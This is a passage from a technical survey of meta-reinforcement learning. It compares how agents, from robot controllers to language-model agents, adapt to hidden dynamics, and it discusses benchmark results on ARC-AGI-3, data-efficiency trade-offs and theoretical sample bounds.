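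After an exploratory episode, Killian and colleagues alternate small updates to z and the network, starting with z. They warn that updating either one too aggressively stops the model from using z or the state. The agent then learns its policy on episodes simulated by the fitted model. On simulated HIV patients, who differ in 22 hidden physiological parameters, this produced a better treatment policy after one episode than a single average model did, and one episode was too little to train a model from scratch. For a real patient, however, the exploratory episode would be a whole course of treatment.

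*Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) removed the wait and let the reward vary as well as the dynamics. The agent keeps a Gaussian belief q(z), which it updates every ten steps with 100 rounds of optimisation, leaving the network weights fixed. The optimisation maximises an ELBO like VariBAD's, computed on the states and rewards so far, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The planner draws values of z from the belief, simulates action sequences under each, and favours those with the highest average reward.

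Perez and colleagues mainly tested their agent on a simulated four-legged robot that had one crippled leg and had to run in a hidden direction. They trained it on 12 combinations of leg and direction. On five new combinations, the agent performed well in the first episode and beat PEARL, which had up to about 15 times as much training data, but they had not tuned PEARL to perform well that early. On a direction absent from training, their agent beat PEARL again, and it did best with separate vectors for dynamics and reward. Every leg had been crippled in training, so only the direction was outside the training range.

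Averaging over the belief still doesn't make a planner probe deliberately. A planner that compares fixed sequences of actions doesn't account for the option of switching after the first result, so in the ten-box example it pushes gently and never learns the friction.

A hidden parameter may also change partway through a run. In *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, Murillo-González and Liu (2025) add a statistical test that detects such changes and gives the dynamics model a label for the current situation. They report better data efficiency and safer driving for a ground vehicle on rough terrain, in simulation and outdoors.

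### Correcting the belief after a failed attempt

Planning at every step is slow. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, which uses a dynamics model to adapt but a policy to choose actions. The model and the policy both receive the same vector z, which the paper calls a belief, although it is a single estimate and not a probability distribution.

Suppose a robot arm lifts a bar at its middle and the left end drops. The way the bar tilts shows on which side the weight lies, whereas a reward of zero would show only that the lift failed. SCOUT compares the outcome with its prediction and adjusts z to reduce

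L(z) = average of ‖ f(z, o, a) − E(o') ‖²

over the attempts so far. Here o is the robot's view before action a, o' is the outcome, E is an encoder that compresses the outcome into a short code, and f predicts that code. The agent takes a few gradient steps on z, with all network weights frozen, and the policy then uses the new z to choose its next attempt.

A lower prediction error does not necessarily lead to a better action, so meta-training has to connect the two. The outer loop updates z on a history of attempts, some of them random and wrong, and then trains the policy to choose the correct action, which the simulator supplies. Because the training gradient passes back through the updates to z, it adjusts the networks and the starting value of z so that correcting the prediction also corrects the action.

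Li and colleagues tested SCOUT on five simulated tasks with hidden friction, centre of mass or mechanism. The table gives the number of attempts before success, averaged over 400 runs.

| Policy | Slide brick | Push bar | Pick up bar | Open box | Turn tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 6.39 | 7.95 | 4.96 | 2.41 | 2.22 |
| PEARL-style encoder | 5.03 | 4.51 | 4.89 | 2.24 | 1.54 |
| Encoder of past attempts | 3.92 | 4.65 | 3.36 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
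| SCOUT | 3.37 | 4.14 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

The encoder of past attempts is the most informative comparison because it has the same kind of policy as SCOUT and sees the same history, but computes its summary in one pass. On the first three tasks, where the hidden quantity is continuous, SCOUT needed about half an attempt fewer than the encoder. The gap almost disappeared on the box and the tap, where one failure is nearly enough to identify the hidden quantity. It was much larger on doors that look alike but open in different ways, where SCOUT fully opened 97% and the encoder 68% with up to 20 steps of history.

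On a real arm, with a weight hidden inside a long box, SCOUT needed 2.2 attempts to pick up the box and 2.9 to push it, compared with 3.3 and 5.6 for the policy without adaptation. Li and colleagues did not run the encoder on the real arm, so these trials show that adapting helps, but not whether gradient steps work better than the encoder.

They also warn that the codes can collapse. The easiest way to make L(z) zero is for E to give every outcome the same code and for f to always predict it. The gradient is then zero as well, and z never changes. On the first five tasks the outer loop prevents this, because the policy can't succeed without an informative z. But the policy can already see which way a half-open door opens, so on many door examples it could ignore z. Li and colleagues added a network to reconstruct the door's movement from the code. Without it, the codes collapsed almost to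 a single point and success fell from 97% to 73%, but the prediction error alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Does a gradient step still help outside the family?

The usual argument for gradient methods is that they should keep improving where a learned memory rule fails. Meta-training determines how a recurrent network updates its memory, and outside the family of training environments, nothing guarantees that an update will reduce the error. A gradient step is computed from the error in the new environment, so a small enough step reduces that error on the data used, however unfamiliar the environment.

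*Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) proves that gradient descent from a deep enough network can approximate any learning procedure, as a recurrent learner can. The advantage must therefore come from the rules that training tends to find, not from what each kind of method can represent. In the paper's experiments, recurrent learners did worse than MAML on tasks outside the training distribution, and a MAML model trained to adapt in five gradient steps kept improving when it took more. But these were prediction tasks with correct answers supplied, which makes gradient descent much easier than when it has to rely on estimated returns.

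Nagabandi and colleagues ran the closest test for hidden dynamics, comparing gradient-based and recurrent versions of their adaptive model on the same data. The gradient-based version performed better overall, including on joint and leg failures absent from training, while the recurrent version did well where a longer history helped. This supports the argument for gradient-based adaptation, though it is one comparison in simulation.

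A step size that is small enough for the training family may be too large for a new environment, because the designer or meta-training tunes it on the training family. Suppose a model predicts that a push of force a moves a box by za, and its loss is half the squared error. Each gradient step with step size α then multiplies the error in z by 1 − αa². With α = 0.5 and pushes of force 1, the error halves at every step. If the new environment requires pushes of force 3, the factor is −3.5 and the error grows with every step.

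What an agent can learn also depends on which numbers the steps can change. SCOUT and Perez and colleagues' agent change only z, so neither can learn physics that no value of z describes. Li and colleagues divided each hidden parameter's range into five segments, trained on the first, third and fifth, and tested on all of them.

| Task | Attempts, trained segments | Attempts, omitted segments | No adaptation, trained on the full range |
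|---|---|---|---|
| Slide brick | 3.14 | 3.36 | 6.39 |
| Push bar | 4.48 | 6.34 | 7.95 |
| Pick up bar | 2.25 | 4.56 | 4.96 |

Performance on sliding hardly dropped, but most of the benefit disappeared when the arm picked up the bar. This loss occurred even though the test required only interpolation, since the omitted segments lay between trained ones.

Nagabandi and colleagues' agent can change every weight in its model, but it resets them at each step and learns only from the last few transitions, so its improvement doesn't accumulate. MAML's improvement can accumulate, but each update takes thousands of steps. Improvement can also accumulate in Killian and colleagues' method, which refines its network between episodes. The methods that adapt within an episode therefore don't keep improving over a long period.

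Memory rules can also work outside their training family if that family is broad enough, as LocoFormer's recovery on shortened legs suggests. Breadth can cause problems for gradient methods. *RotoGBML* (2023), which concerns supervised learning, describes how tasks with large gradients can dominate the shared starting point when training mixes very different kinds of task, leaving it unable to adapt to new ones. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* handles unfamiliar environments by training several adaptive policies for different degrees of mismatch between training and test, then choosing among them at test time.

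Gradient steps also take time during deployment. On the doors, SCOUT's five steps took 52 milliseconds, compared with 4 for the encoder of past attempts. That delay is negligible between two attempts to open a door but too long for a robot making 50 decisions a second. Methods that plan must also simulate hundreds of action sequences before they act. But with a dynamics model, the agent can guard against bad updates by comparing how well the old and new weights predict the next few transitions, and returning to the old ones if the update made the predictions worse.

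## In-context adaptation in pretrained sequence models and language-model agents

An RL² agent learns to adapt by collecting reward in many environments. A transformer can also learn to adapt from recordings of other agents, without acting during its own training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate ordinary reinforcement-learning agents throughout their learning, from their first random moves to competent play. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, credit that paper with the term "in-context reinforcement learning", which means adapting through the context alone, with the trained weights fixed.

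### Imitating an agent that is still learning

Algorithm distillation works as follows:

1. Train a separate agent from scratch on each of many tasks, and save everything it observes, does and earns, in order.
2. Cut these learning histories into stretches that span several episodes, and train one transformer to predict each action from the steps before it.
3. Place the transformer in a new task with an empty context. Its own actions and their results fill the context, and the oldest steps drop out when there is no more room.

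The training loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation, hₜ₋₁ is the history before it, and the sum runs over all steps and tasks. The transformer receives the rewards as inputs, but the loss doesn't ask it to maximise them.

The transformer still improves with practice because the recorded agents did. Suppose part of a recording shows an agent wandering a dark room for two episodes and finding the goal at the end of the second. In the third episode, the agent heads towards the goal slightly more often. To predict those moves, the transformer has to infer the goal's position from the earlier episodes and produce a slightly better policy than the one it has just seen. In a new task, it does the same with the record of its own episodes, and the improvements accumulate.

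The context must be long enough to show the improvement. Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer needed two to four episodes of context to become nearly optimal. A transformer trained only on expert play, which contains no improvement, failed to explore or learn in most of their tests.

These tests hid the goal and kept the dynamics the same. In one, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions appeared in training. Algorithm distillation matched the final score of RL² on this task and came within 13% of it in a 3D maze that the agent saw as images.

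In a ten-armed bandit experiment, the rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in testing. A transformer trained to imitate a hand-designed algorithm did nearly as well as that algorithm in the test, while RL² failed to adapt. Moeini and colleagues consider this the first remarkable case of in-context reinforcement learning outside the training distribution. They mention the hypothesis that earlier agents only matched a new task to the most similar training task, but say the reason for the stronger generalisation is still an open question.

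Algorithm distillation adapts slowly. Laskin and colleagues ran their agents for up to 1,000 episodes in each new room, and on a physical robot each failed episode could do damage, a problem that Safe Algorithm Distillation addresses. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that collecting the training histories can also require thousands of reinforcement-learning runs. It adds that the ability to learn from context is unstable and can fade as training continues, when the network starts to rely on what its weights have memorised.

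### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did without learning histories. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a set D of transitions from one task, together with a separate state s, and learns to predict the optimal action a* in that state by minimising

−log M(a* | s, D)

The transitions can come from random play, because only the action label has to be good. OmniRL's training used the same kind of label.

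This training leads to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. Each label comes from the optimal policy of the task that produced D, but D usually fits several tasks. The prediction with the lowest loss is therefore

P(a | s, D) = Σ P(task | D) · P(a is the optimal choice in s for that task)

Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to posterior sampling, which draws a task from the belief and takes that task's best action. Lee and colleagues prove this for whole episodes, assuming that the network fits its training distribution exactly and also receives its earlier choices in the episode as input, which keeps its actions consistent with one sampled task. The version they tested omits those choices from the input and only approximates posterior sampling when a task has many steps.

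In the ten-box example, half the training floors would be labeled "hard", so with an empty D the network pushes hard half the time. Lee and colleagues add new data to D after each episode. With that schedule, the robot averages 5 points in its first episode, the same as with Thompson sampling. If the designer adds each push to D immediately, the average rises to 17, close to the best possible 18, because the robot soon pushes hard by chance and learns the friction.

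That chance exists only because a hard push is the best action on some floors. In the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, pulling the eleventh arm reveals which arm pays 5, but the eleventh arm is never the best one. It would never appear as a training label, so a perfectly trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer would never pull it. The agent trained on reward pulled it first. Training on optimal actions is therefore risky when the agent may need to take an action purely for information.

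The method works well when ordinary actions provide enough evidence. Lee and colleagues tested it on 20 new goals in a 10 × 10 dark room. Given random data with an average return of 1.1, their Decision-Pretrained Transformer achieved 61.5. Algorithm distillation did worse with random data because it learns to improve on the behaviour in its context rather than go straight to the best behaviour. Starting without data, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer also solved the rooms faster than algorithm distillation on average and ended with a higher return than RL². Labels from agents trained with PPO worked about as well as optimal labels, which can be hard to obtain.

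### Getting past a slow teacher

Standard algorithms change their policies gradually, sometimes by design. A teacher algorithm that finds the goal once may therefore miss it in the next twenty episodes, and a transformer that predicts the teacher accurately will miss it too. Moeini and colleagues cite evidence that how quickly the teacher improves in the recorded histories directly affects how quickly the transformer improves in a new task.

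A simple remedy is to make the teacher appear to learn faster. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, and the resulting transformer needed less data than its teacher. Moeini and colleagues also describe artificial histories, which require no learning agent. Researchers make them by adding noise to expert play and gradually reducing the noise.

Planning lets the transformer depart from its teacher. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, introduced DICP, which trains the same transformer to predict the next observation, the reward and the remaining return as well as the teacher's action:

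L = L_imitation + λ L_dynamics

Even when the teacher learns slowly, its records correctly show what each action led to, so its slowness doesn't carry over to the dynamics predictions. The agent replans at every step, like the robots of Nagabandi and colleagues, but its transformer also proposes the actions to compare and can extend the most promising sequences.

One of Son and colleagues' tests hides the dynamics of a dark room from the agent. The goal is always in the opposite corner, but the agent doesn't know which direction each of its five actions moves it, or which one leaves it in place. Of the 120 possible arrangements, the test uses ones absent from training. Versions with planning consistently outperformed those without it.

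The table below gives success rates on five Meta-World robot-arm tasks in which the object and goal positions vary. IDT, the In-context Decision Transformer, predicts high-level decisions that each guide several actions.

| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 86% | 88% | 96% | 67% | 73% |
| Algorithm distillation with planning | 84% | 87% | 97% | 71% | 83% |
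| IDT | 100% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| IDT with planning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Planning clearly helped on peg insertion but made little difference to algorithm distillation on the three easiest tasks. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DICP as especially useful when the teacher behaves suboptimally, but this benefit seems to have a limit. When Son and colleagues used a much weaker teacher, which they had not tuned for these tasks, IDT succeeded on 17% of pick-and-place tests without planning and 20% with it. Planning probably added little because the planner chooses only among actions that the imitation part proposes.

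The agents had up to 200,000 steps, or 400 episodes, in each new Meta-World task. In the experiments that varied how much the agents planned, they started planning only once the context was full, which takes four episodes in the dark room. DICP therefore shortens a long adaptation but has not been shown to help within the first episode.

In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that the returns of algorithm distillation sometimes drop sharply during adaptation. They suspect that returns from a few episodes are too noisy a guide, so they add a value to each step in the context that estimates the return the agent can expect given what it has learned so far.

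Zhang and colleagues measure the average return of each saved version of the teacher and attach it to the steps that version recorded. The transformer is trained to predict this average as well as the action. In a new task, it adds its own predictions to the context, where they can influence later actions. The idea comes from actor-critic learning, which can judge an action by the next reward plus a discounted estimate of what will follow, r + γv, without waiting for the whole return. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison a working interpretation because they have not proved that the transformer performs an actor-critic update.

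On 20 unseen mazes of one type, adding values raised the average return from 0.929 to 0.945 and reduced the frequency of instability from 3.4% to 1.6%. On a larger type of maze, return rose from 0.865 to 0.902 and instability fell from 15.8% to 13.2%. These gains are smaller than the variation between individual mazes. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method adapts robustly when the dynamics change.

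### Teaching a language model to use a failed attempt

A language model is pretrained on text before meta-training begins. It can read a task description and write notes to itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning still gives it little incentive to explore. If each attempt is rewarded separately, a failed attempt receives no reward, even when it reveals information that would help in later attempts.

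Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this with LaMer, which trains a model on trials of up to three episodes. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. It then starts again from the same initial state, with the earlier attempt and the reflection in its context. The trial ends when an attempt succeeds. The credit for an action in episode n is

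G = gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …

where gₙ is the return from that action to the end of its episode, and the other terms are the returns of whole later episodes. The default γ is 0.6. If success earns 1 point and there is no discounting within an episode, the actions in a failed first attempt receive a credit of 0.6 when the second attempt succeeds and 0.36 when only the third does. Training also rewards each reflection according to the result of the next episode.

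Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. The table compares LaMer's success rates with those of the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method, which used the same number of episodes per training update.

| Task | Ordinary RL, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | Ordinary RL, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
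|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Prompting the model without further training never got above 13%, even when it wrote reflections. On Minesweeper and the shopping task, LaMer was worse than ordinary training on the first attempt but much better by the third. This trade-off is reasonable only if the agent can try again.

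A repeated Minesweeper board has its mines in the same places, so the model can use what it uncovered before. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the model's improvement must come from trying a different plan. None of these tasks tests whether the model can identify new physics.

LaMer performed better with only reflections in its context than with only the records of earlier attempts. It solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts using reflections, compared with 34.8% using records. On Minesweeper, the figures were 80.5% and 69.5%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give more concise and focused guidance.

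After training on four kinds of household task described in text, LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that required cooling an object, a kind absent from training, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 58.1%. On tasks that required placing two objects, also absent from training, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another.

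ORBIT tests transfer between different games. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Each game has a different hidden quantity, such as the composition of the Blackjack deck or the opponent's tendencies in rock-paper-scissors. Each trial has three episodes, and the model's reward is the number of episodes it wins. It gets no points for partial progress, partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores points without doing the task.

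They then tested the models on mazes and Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden sequence. The table gives success rates in the third episode for the model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary RL on the same five games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Ordinary training helped in the maze but not in Mastermind, where the model must combine the feedback from several guesses. Ordinary training also produced much of the improvement in maze exploration. After a failed first episode, the original model visited 1.6 new positions in the second, compared with 4.1 for the model with ordinary training and 4.7 for ORBIT.

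Lin and colleagues also report that their 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two test games. For this larger model, however, they chose the version that did best on those same games during training, which probably inflates the result somewhat. The test games were new to the meta-training, but the language model's original training text surely included Mastermind and mazes. Mastermind also resembles Wordle, since both give structured feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence. The results show useful transfer, but to games closer to the training data than "unseen games" may suggest.

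### Working out the rules in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses purpose-built games. Each is a visual puzzle on a 64 × 64 grid with no instructions. The agent has to discover what its actions do, what it controls and what counts as winning (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). Successive levels recombine the same rules into harder puzzles (*Schema*, 2026). There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for the organisers' own evaluations and 55 private ones for competition.

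The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a larger number a, its score for that level is

(h/a)²

An agent that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 therefore gets a quarter of the credit, and later levels carry more weight. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (2026). In the terms of the meta-training objective, K is 0, because every experiment counts against the score. An early experiment can still improve the overall score, since knowledge of the rules carries over to later levels.

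Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper gives the best score at launch as 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two same-day scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

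A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it is neutral between providers. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context-management features, which affect what information from earlier play the model can still use. An agent could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by being more efficient but failing some levels.

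For an agent that adapts through its context, managing that context is part of the adaptation method. LaMer's results with different kinds of memory show a similar effect on a small scale, though Jiang and colleagues retrained the model for each kind. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models, because the 99.9% also reflects OpenAI's software. Neither figure shows whether training over several episodes, as in LaMer and ORBIT, contributed to the result.

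### How this differs from inferring friction

A controller can infer friction from small differences between the movements it commands and those its sensors measure. A language model may instead get a message that a product is out of stock or that a guess has two correct digits, and one such message can rule out most of the possibilities. The model can also store its conclusion as a sentence, as LaMer does in its reflections.

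A language model also has far broader prior knowledge than a robot controller, which learns from the parameter ranges its designer chose. The language model can draw on everything it has read about keys, doors, mazes and games, so it can consider explanations that no designer listed. But nobody can write down the probabilities it starts with, so a designer can't calculate the Bayes-optimal score as in the ten-box example. The environment family also has no written definition, so a designer can't draw new games from it the way they can draw new values of friction. In ARC-AGI-3, people have to invent each game, and human players provide the standard of comparison.

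The two kinds of agent also work under different time limits. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) deliberately reduces data, time, computation and risk to a single measure, the number of actions. The game pauses until the model chooses an action, whereas a robot keeps moving while its controller computes.

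## What fast adaptation costs in data

"Sample efficiency" has two meanings in meta-reinforcement learning. It can refer to the number of environment steps used in meta-training, summed over all the training environments, or to the number of steps the trained agent needs to adapt to one new environment. Claims about sample efficiency often cover only one of these. Similarly, an ARC-AGI-3 score measures how many actions a model takes in a new game but does not include anything that went into training the model.

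Beck and colleagues describe meta-reinforcement learning as a trade in which meta-training takes much more data than ordinary training, but the agent needs less data to adapt later. The agent also loses some generality, because its way of learning fits the family of tasks it trained on. Papers don't always make clear whether they measured the data used for meta-training or for adaptation. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that many papers present performance measures only in figures or captions, without a mathematical definition, which makes fair comparison difficult.

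### Cheap to train, slow to adapt

In 2019, Rakelly and colleagues reported that PEARL used 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training steps than earlier methods, including RL² and MAML. They ran those methods for 100 million steps, so PEARL needed roughly 1 to 5 million. Its final returns were also 50 to 100% higher on five of the six benchmarks, averaged over three training runs. Most of the saving comes from reusing old data, which the earlier methods discarded after each update.

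PEARL needs less training data than RL² but adapts more slowly to a new environment. Rakelly and colleagues scored it only after two practice episodes, or 400 steps, whereas RL² can adapt within the first episode. MAML needs a lot of training data and is also slow to adapt. PEARL's lower data requirement in training doesn't help a robot that can't risk two poor episodes.

### When meta-training pays for itself

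Suppose meta-training costs M steps, adapting to one new environment costs a steps, and learning one environment from scratch to the same standard costs s steps. Over n new environments, the meta-trained agent uses M + na steps in total and the alternative uses ns. Meta-training is cheaper when

n > M / (s − a)

With invented values of M = 100 million, s = 1 million and a = 1,000, the right-hand side is 100.1, so meta-training saves data once there are at least 101 environments. Adapting instantly (a = 0) would leave that minimum at 101, whereas halving M would reduce it to 51. In this example, using less data for meta-training matters far more to the overall saving than adapting faster.

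But the formula gives all steps equal weight, which is usually unrealistic. Meta-training can run in a simulator, while the robot has to adapt in the real world. At 50 decisions a second, learning from scratch for 1 million steps takes 5.6 hours of clumsy behaviour on real hardware, while adapting for 1,000 steps takes 20 seconds. If one real step counts as much as 100 simulated ones, the break-even point falls from 101 environments to two. Beck and colleagues argue similarly about safety-critical uses, where exploring in the real world is dangerous and a large investment in a laboratory or simulator can be worthwhile.

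The same calculation applies to computation. Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a specialist for one robot, so it saves computation only if it is used on more than about 500 robots.

Learning from scratch is also a weak rival. A designer could instead train one ordinary policy on many environments and fine-tune it in each new one, which means continuing the same reinforcement learning there. If this pretraining costs P steps and each fine-tuning costs f, with M greater than P and f greater than a, the condition becomes

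n > (M − P) / (f − a)

With P = 50 million pretraining steps and f = 100,000 fine-tuning steps per environment, also invented values, meta-training uses less data in total once there are 506 new environments. If fine-tuning takes only 10,000 steps, that number rises to 5,556. If pretraining and meta-training take the same number of steps, meta-training is better from the first new environment, provided it adapts in fewer steps than fine-tuning and performs as well. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

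### Fine-tuning is hard to beat on new tasks

*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared the two approaches on image-based tasks. In Coinrun, a platform game, every method trained for 100 million steps on up to 10,000 levels, then for 2 million steps on each of 20 unseen levels. On the unseen levels, the fine-tuned policy learned fastest and performed best at the end. Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, also improved, but from a worse starting point, and RL² didn't improve.

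They also trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this with five different test tasks. Fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL. On Atari games, with 100,000 steps in each new game, even learning from scratch was competitive. Pretraining, whether for fine-tuning or meta-learning, saved little data on each new game, so it would take a great many games to save as much data as the pretraining used.

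These results are weak evidence about hidden friction, because Mandi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single observation. They regard a change in friction as a variation of one task, and an easier problem. They attribute PEARL's failure to training tasks that looked so different that its encoder never had to learn to use the context, which it would have to do if two floors looked the same but differed in friction. The fine-tuning budgets are also far longer than a single episode. A robot would need 11 hours for 2 million steps and 33 minutes for 100,000.

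Some evidence comes from settings closer to hidden dynamics. Mandi and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining on variations of a task, followed by fine-tuning, matched meta-reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) studied simulated running and hopping robots that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. It concludes that fine-tuning may be more practical when more demonstrations are available, since it avoids demanding meta-training. Pretraining on many environments before fine-tuning usually worked better than starting from a single standard one. A designer who can collect data in each new environment should therefore try fine-tuning first, although there is hardly time for it within a single episode.

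*Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison, gives data budgets for both training and testing. It compares a transformer agent, ECET, with six other methods, though not every test included all seven. Each method trained for 10 million steps on simulated running tasks and 50 million on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per method. Testing on the running tasks lasted five episodes of up to 200 steps. ECET, TrMRL and VariBAD performed robustly on all three running tasks. PEARL was not among them, although Rakelly and colleagues (2019) had found it well ahead on similar tasks.

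| Comparison | Training steps | Steps in each new environment | What differs between environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakelly and colleagues, PEARL | roughly 1 to 5 million | 400 before scoring | Goal, direction or speed; the body in one benchmark |
| Mandi and colleagues, Coinrun | 100 million | 2 million | Layout and colours |
| Shala and colleagues, running | 10 million | up to 1,000 | Direction or speed |

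The number of steps allowed in a new environment varies by a factor of 5,000 across the rows, so "adapts to new tasks" means something quite different in each. Equal training budgets also favour methods that train quickly. RL² had 100 million training steps in Rakelly and colleagues' tests but only 10 million in Shala and colleagues' newer comparison on running tasks, so a low score there may reflect slow training more than poor adaptation. More training may not be enough for harder task families. On Meta-World tasks of kinds absent from training, even ECET succeeded only about 35 to 40% of the time.

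Shala and colleagues didn't measure how long learning from scratch takes, so their figures don't give a break-even point. With the hypothetical s of 1 million, a budget of 10 million would save data overall after 11 environments. Only one benchmark in the table, the walker with 40 training bodies and 10 test bodies, hides the dynamics.

### How many environments are enough

The designer has to supply enough different environments as well as enough total training steps. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) derived a number of environments that suffices for nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour. They assume that the designer draws n environments independently from the true prior f and knows the hidden parameter φ of each. The designer places a small Gaussian bump on each known value, averages the bumps into an estimated prior f̂, and computes the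 Bayes-optimal policy for f̂ instead of f.

The cost of this substitution is the regret, meaning how much worse the policy does on average than the true Bayes-optimal one. For any fixed policy, swapping f for f̂ changes the expected total cost by at most CT‖f − f̂‖₁, where C is the largest possible cost of a step, T is the number of steps in a trial, and the last factor measures the distance between the two priors. Regret compares two policies, which doubles the bound. A known result on density estimation then limits the distance, so that with probability at least 1 − 1/n,

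regret ≤ 2CTV c (log n / n)^(α/(2α + d))

Here d is the number of hidden parameters, V is the volume of the space they can occupy, α (at most 1) measures how smooth the prior is, and c is a constant that depends on d and the prior.

With α = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2^(d+2) times as many environments, where d is the number of hidden parameters. That is 8 times as many for one parameter, 32 for three and 4,096 for ten. V usually grows exponentially with d as well.

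Many sets of environments with long parameter lists vary mainly along a smaller number of directions, d′. Rimon and colleagues show that d′ then replaces d in the exponent, provided the dynamics change smoothly with φ. The bound also gains a term for errors in finding those directions and for variation outside them. Rapid Motor Adaptation uses a neural network to compress 17 simulator parameters into eight numbers. The theorem covers only linear compression, but if it applied here, halving the part of the bound with that exponent would take about 1,000 times as many environments instead of 500,000.

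An earlier bound by Tamar and colleagues does not have d in the exponent, but it grows exponentially with trial length. It also requires that anything that can happen in one environment can happen in all of them. The ten-box floors do not meet this condition, because a hard push always overshoots on one floor and never on the other. Rimon and colleagues' bound suits long trials with few hidden parameters.

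Both results give an amount of data that is sufficient, but less can be enough in practice. Rimon and colleagues trained VariBAD to find a hidden goal on a half-circle, whose position takes one number to describe. With 40 training goals, it performed almost optimally on 50 new ones, and with 10 it failed. Wang and colleagues needed about 10,000 training worlds for their random 16-state worlds, which have no such simple description. The theory also assumes that the designer can compute the exact Bayes-optimal policy for f̂, whereas a deep network only approximates it.

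### When nobody reveals which environment it was

If the family contains only L separate environments, the number of training draws in Rimon and colleagues' analysis grows roughly in proportion to L. But Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) prove in *RL for Latent MDPs* that learning can take a number of episodes exponential in L. The results differ because Rimon and colleagues assume the designer knows every training environment, whereas Kwon and colleagues' learner gets one of the L environments at random in each episode and never finds out which it was.

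For S states, A actions and a permitted shortfall of ε in the return, their worst case needs at least on the order of

(SA/L)^L / ε²

episodes. With SA = 100, and leaving out ε and a constant factor, that is 2,500 episodes for two environments, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. The proof builds something like a combination lock. One sequence of L actions earns a reward of 1, in one environment only, and every wrong sequence earns nothing and gives no clue. The learner can only keep trying combinations.

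The bound applies to training episodes, so it doesn't limit how quickly a trained agent adapts. It also doesn't imply that every family of environments is hard. Friction, for example, is unlike a combination lock because a slightly wrong push still gives the agent some information, and similar friction values have similar effects.

Revealing the environment's identity after each episode removes the exponential data requirement, with no further assumptions about the environments. With N actions in total and H steps per episode, the learner's total shortfall is at most on the order of HS√(LAN), if it has a good enough planner. The average shortfall per action shrinks towards zero as 1/√N. The agent still can't see φ during the episode, so it has to learn to act under uncertainty. A simulator can readily supply the environment's identity after each episode, but this information isn't available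 to a fleet of robots on unlabelled floors.

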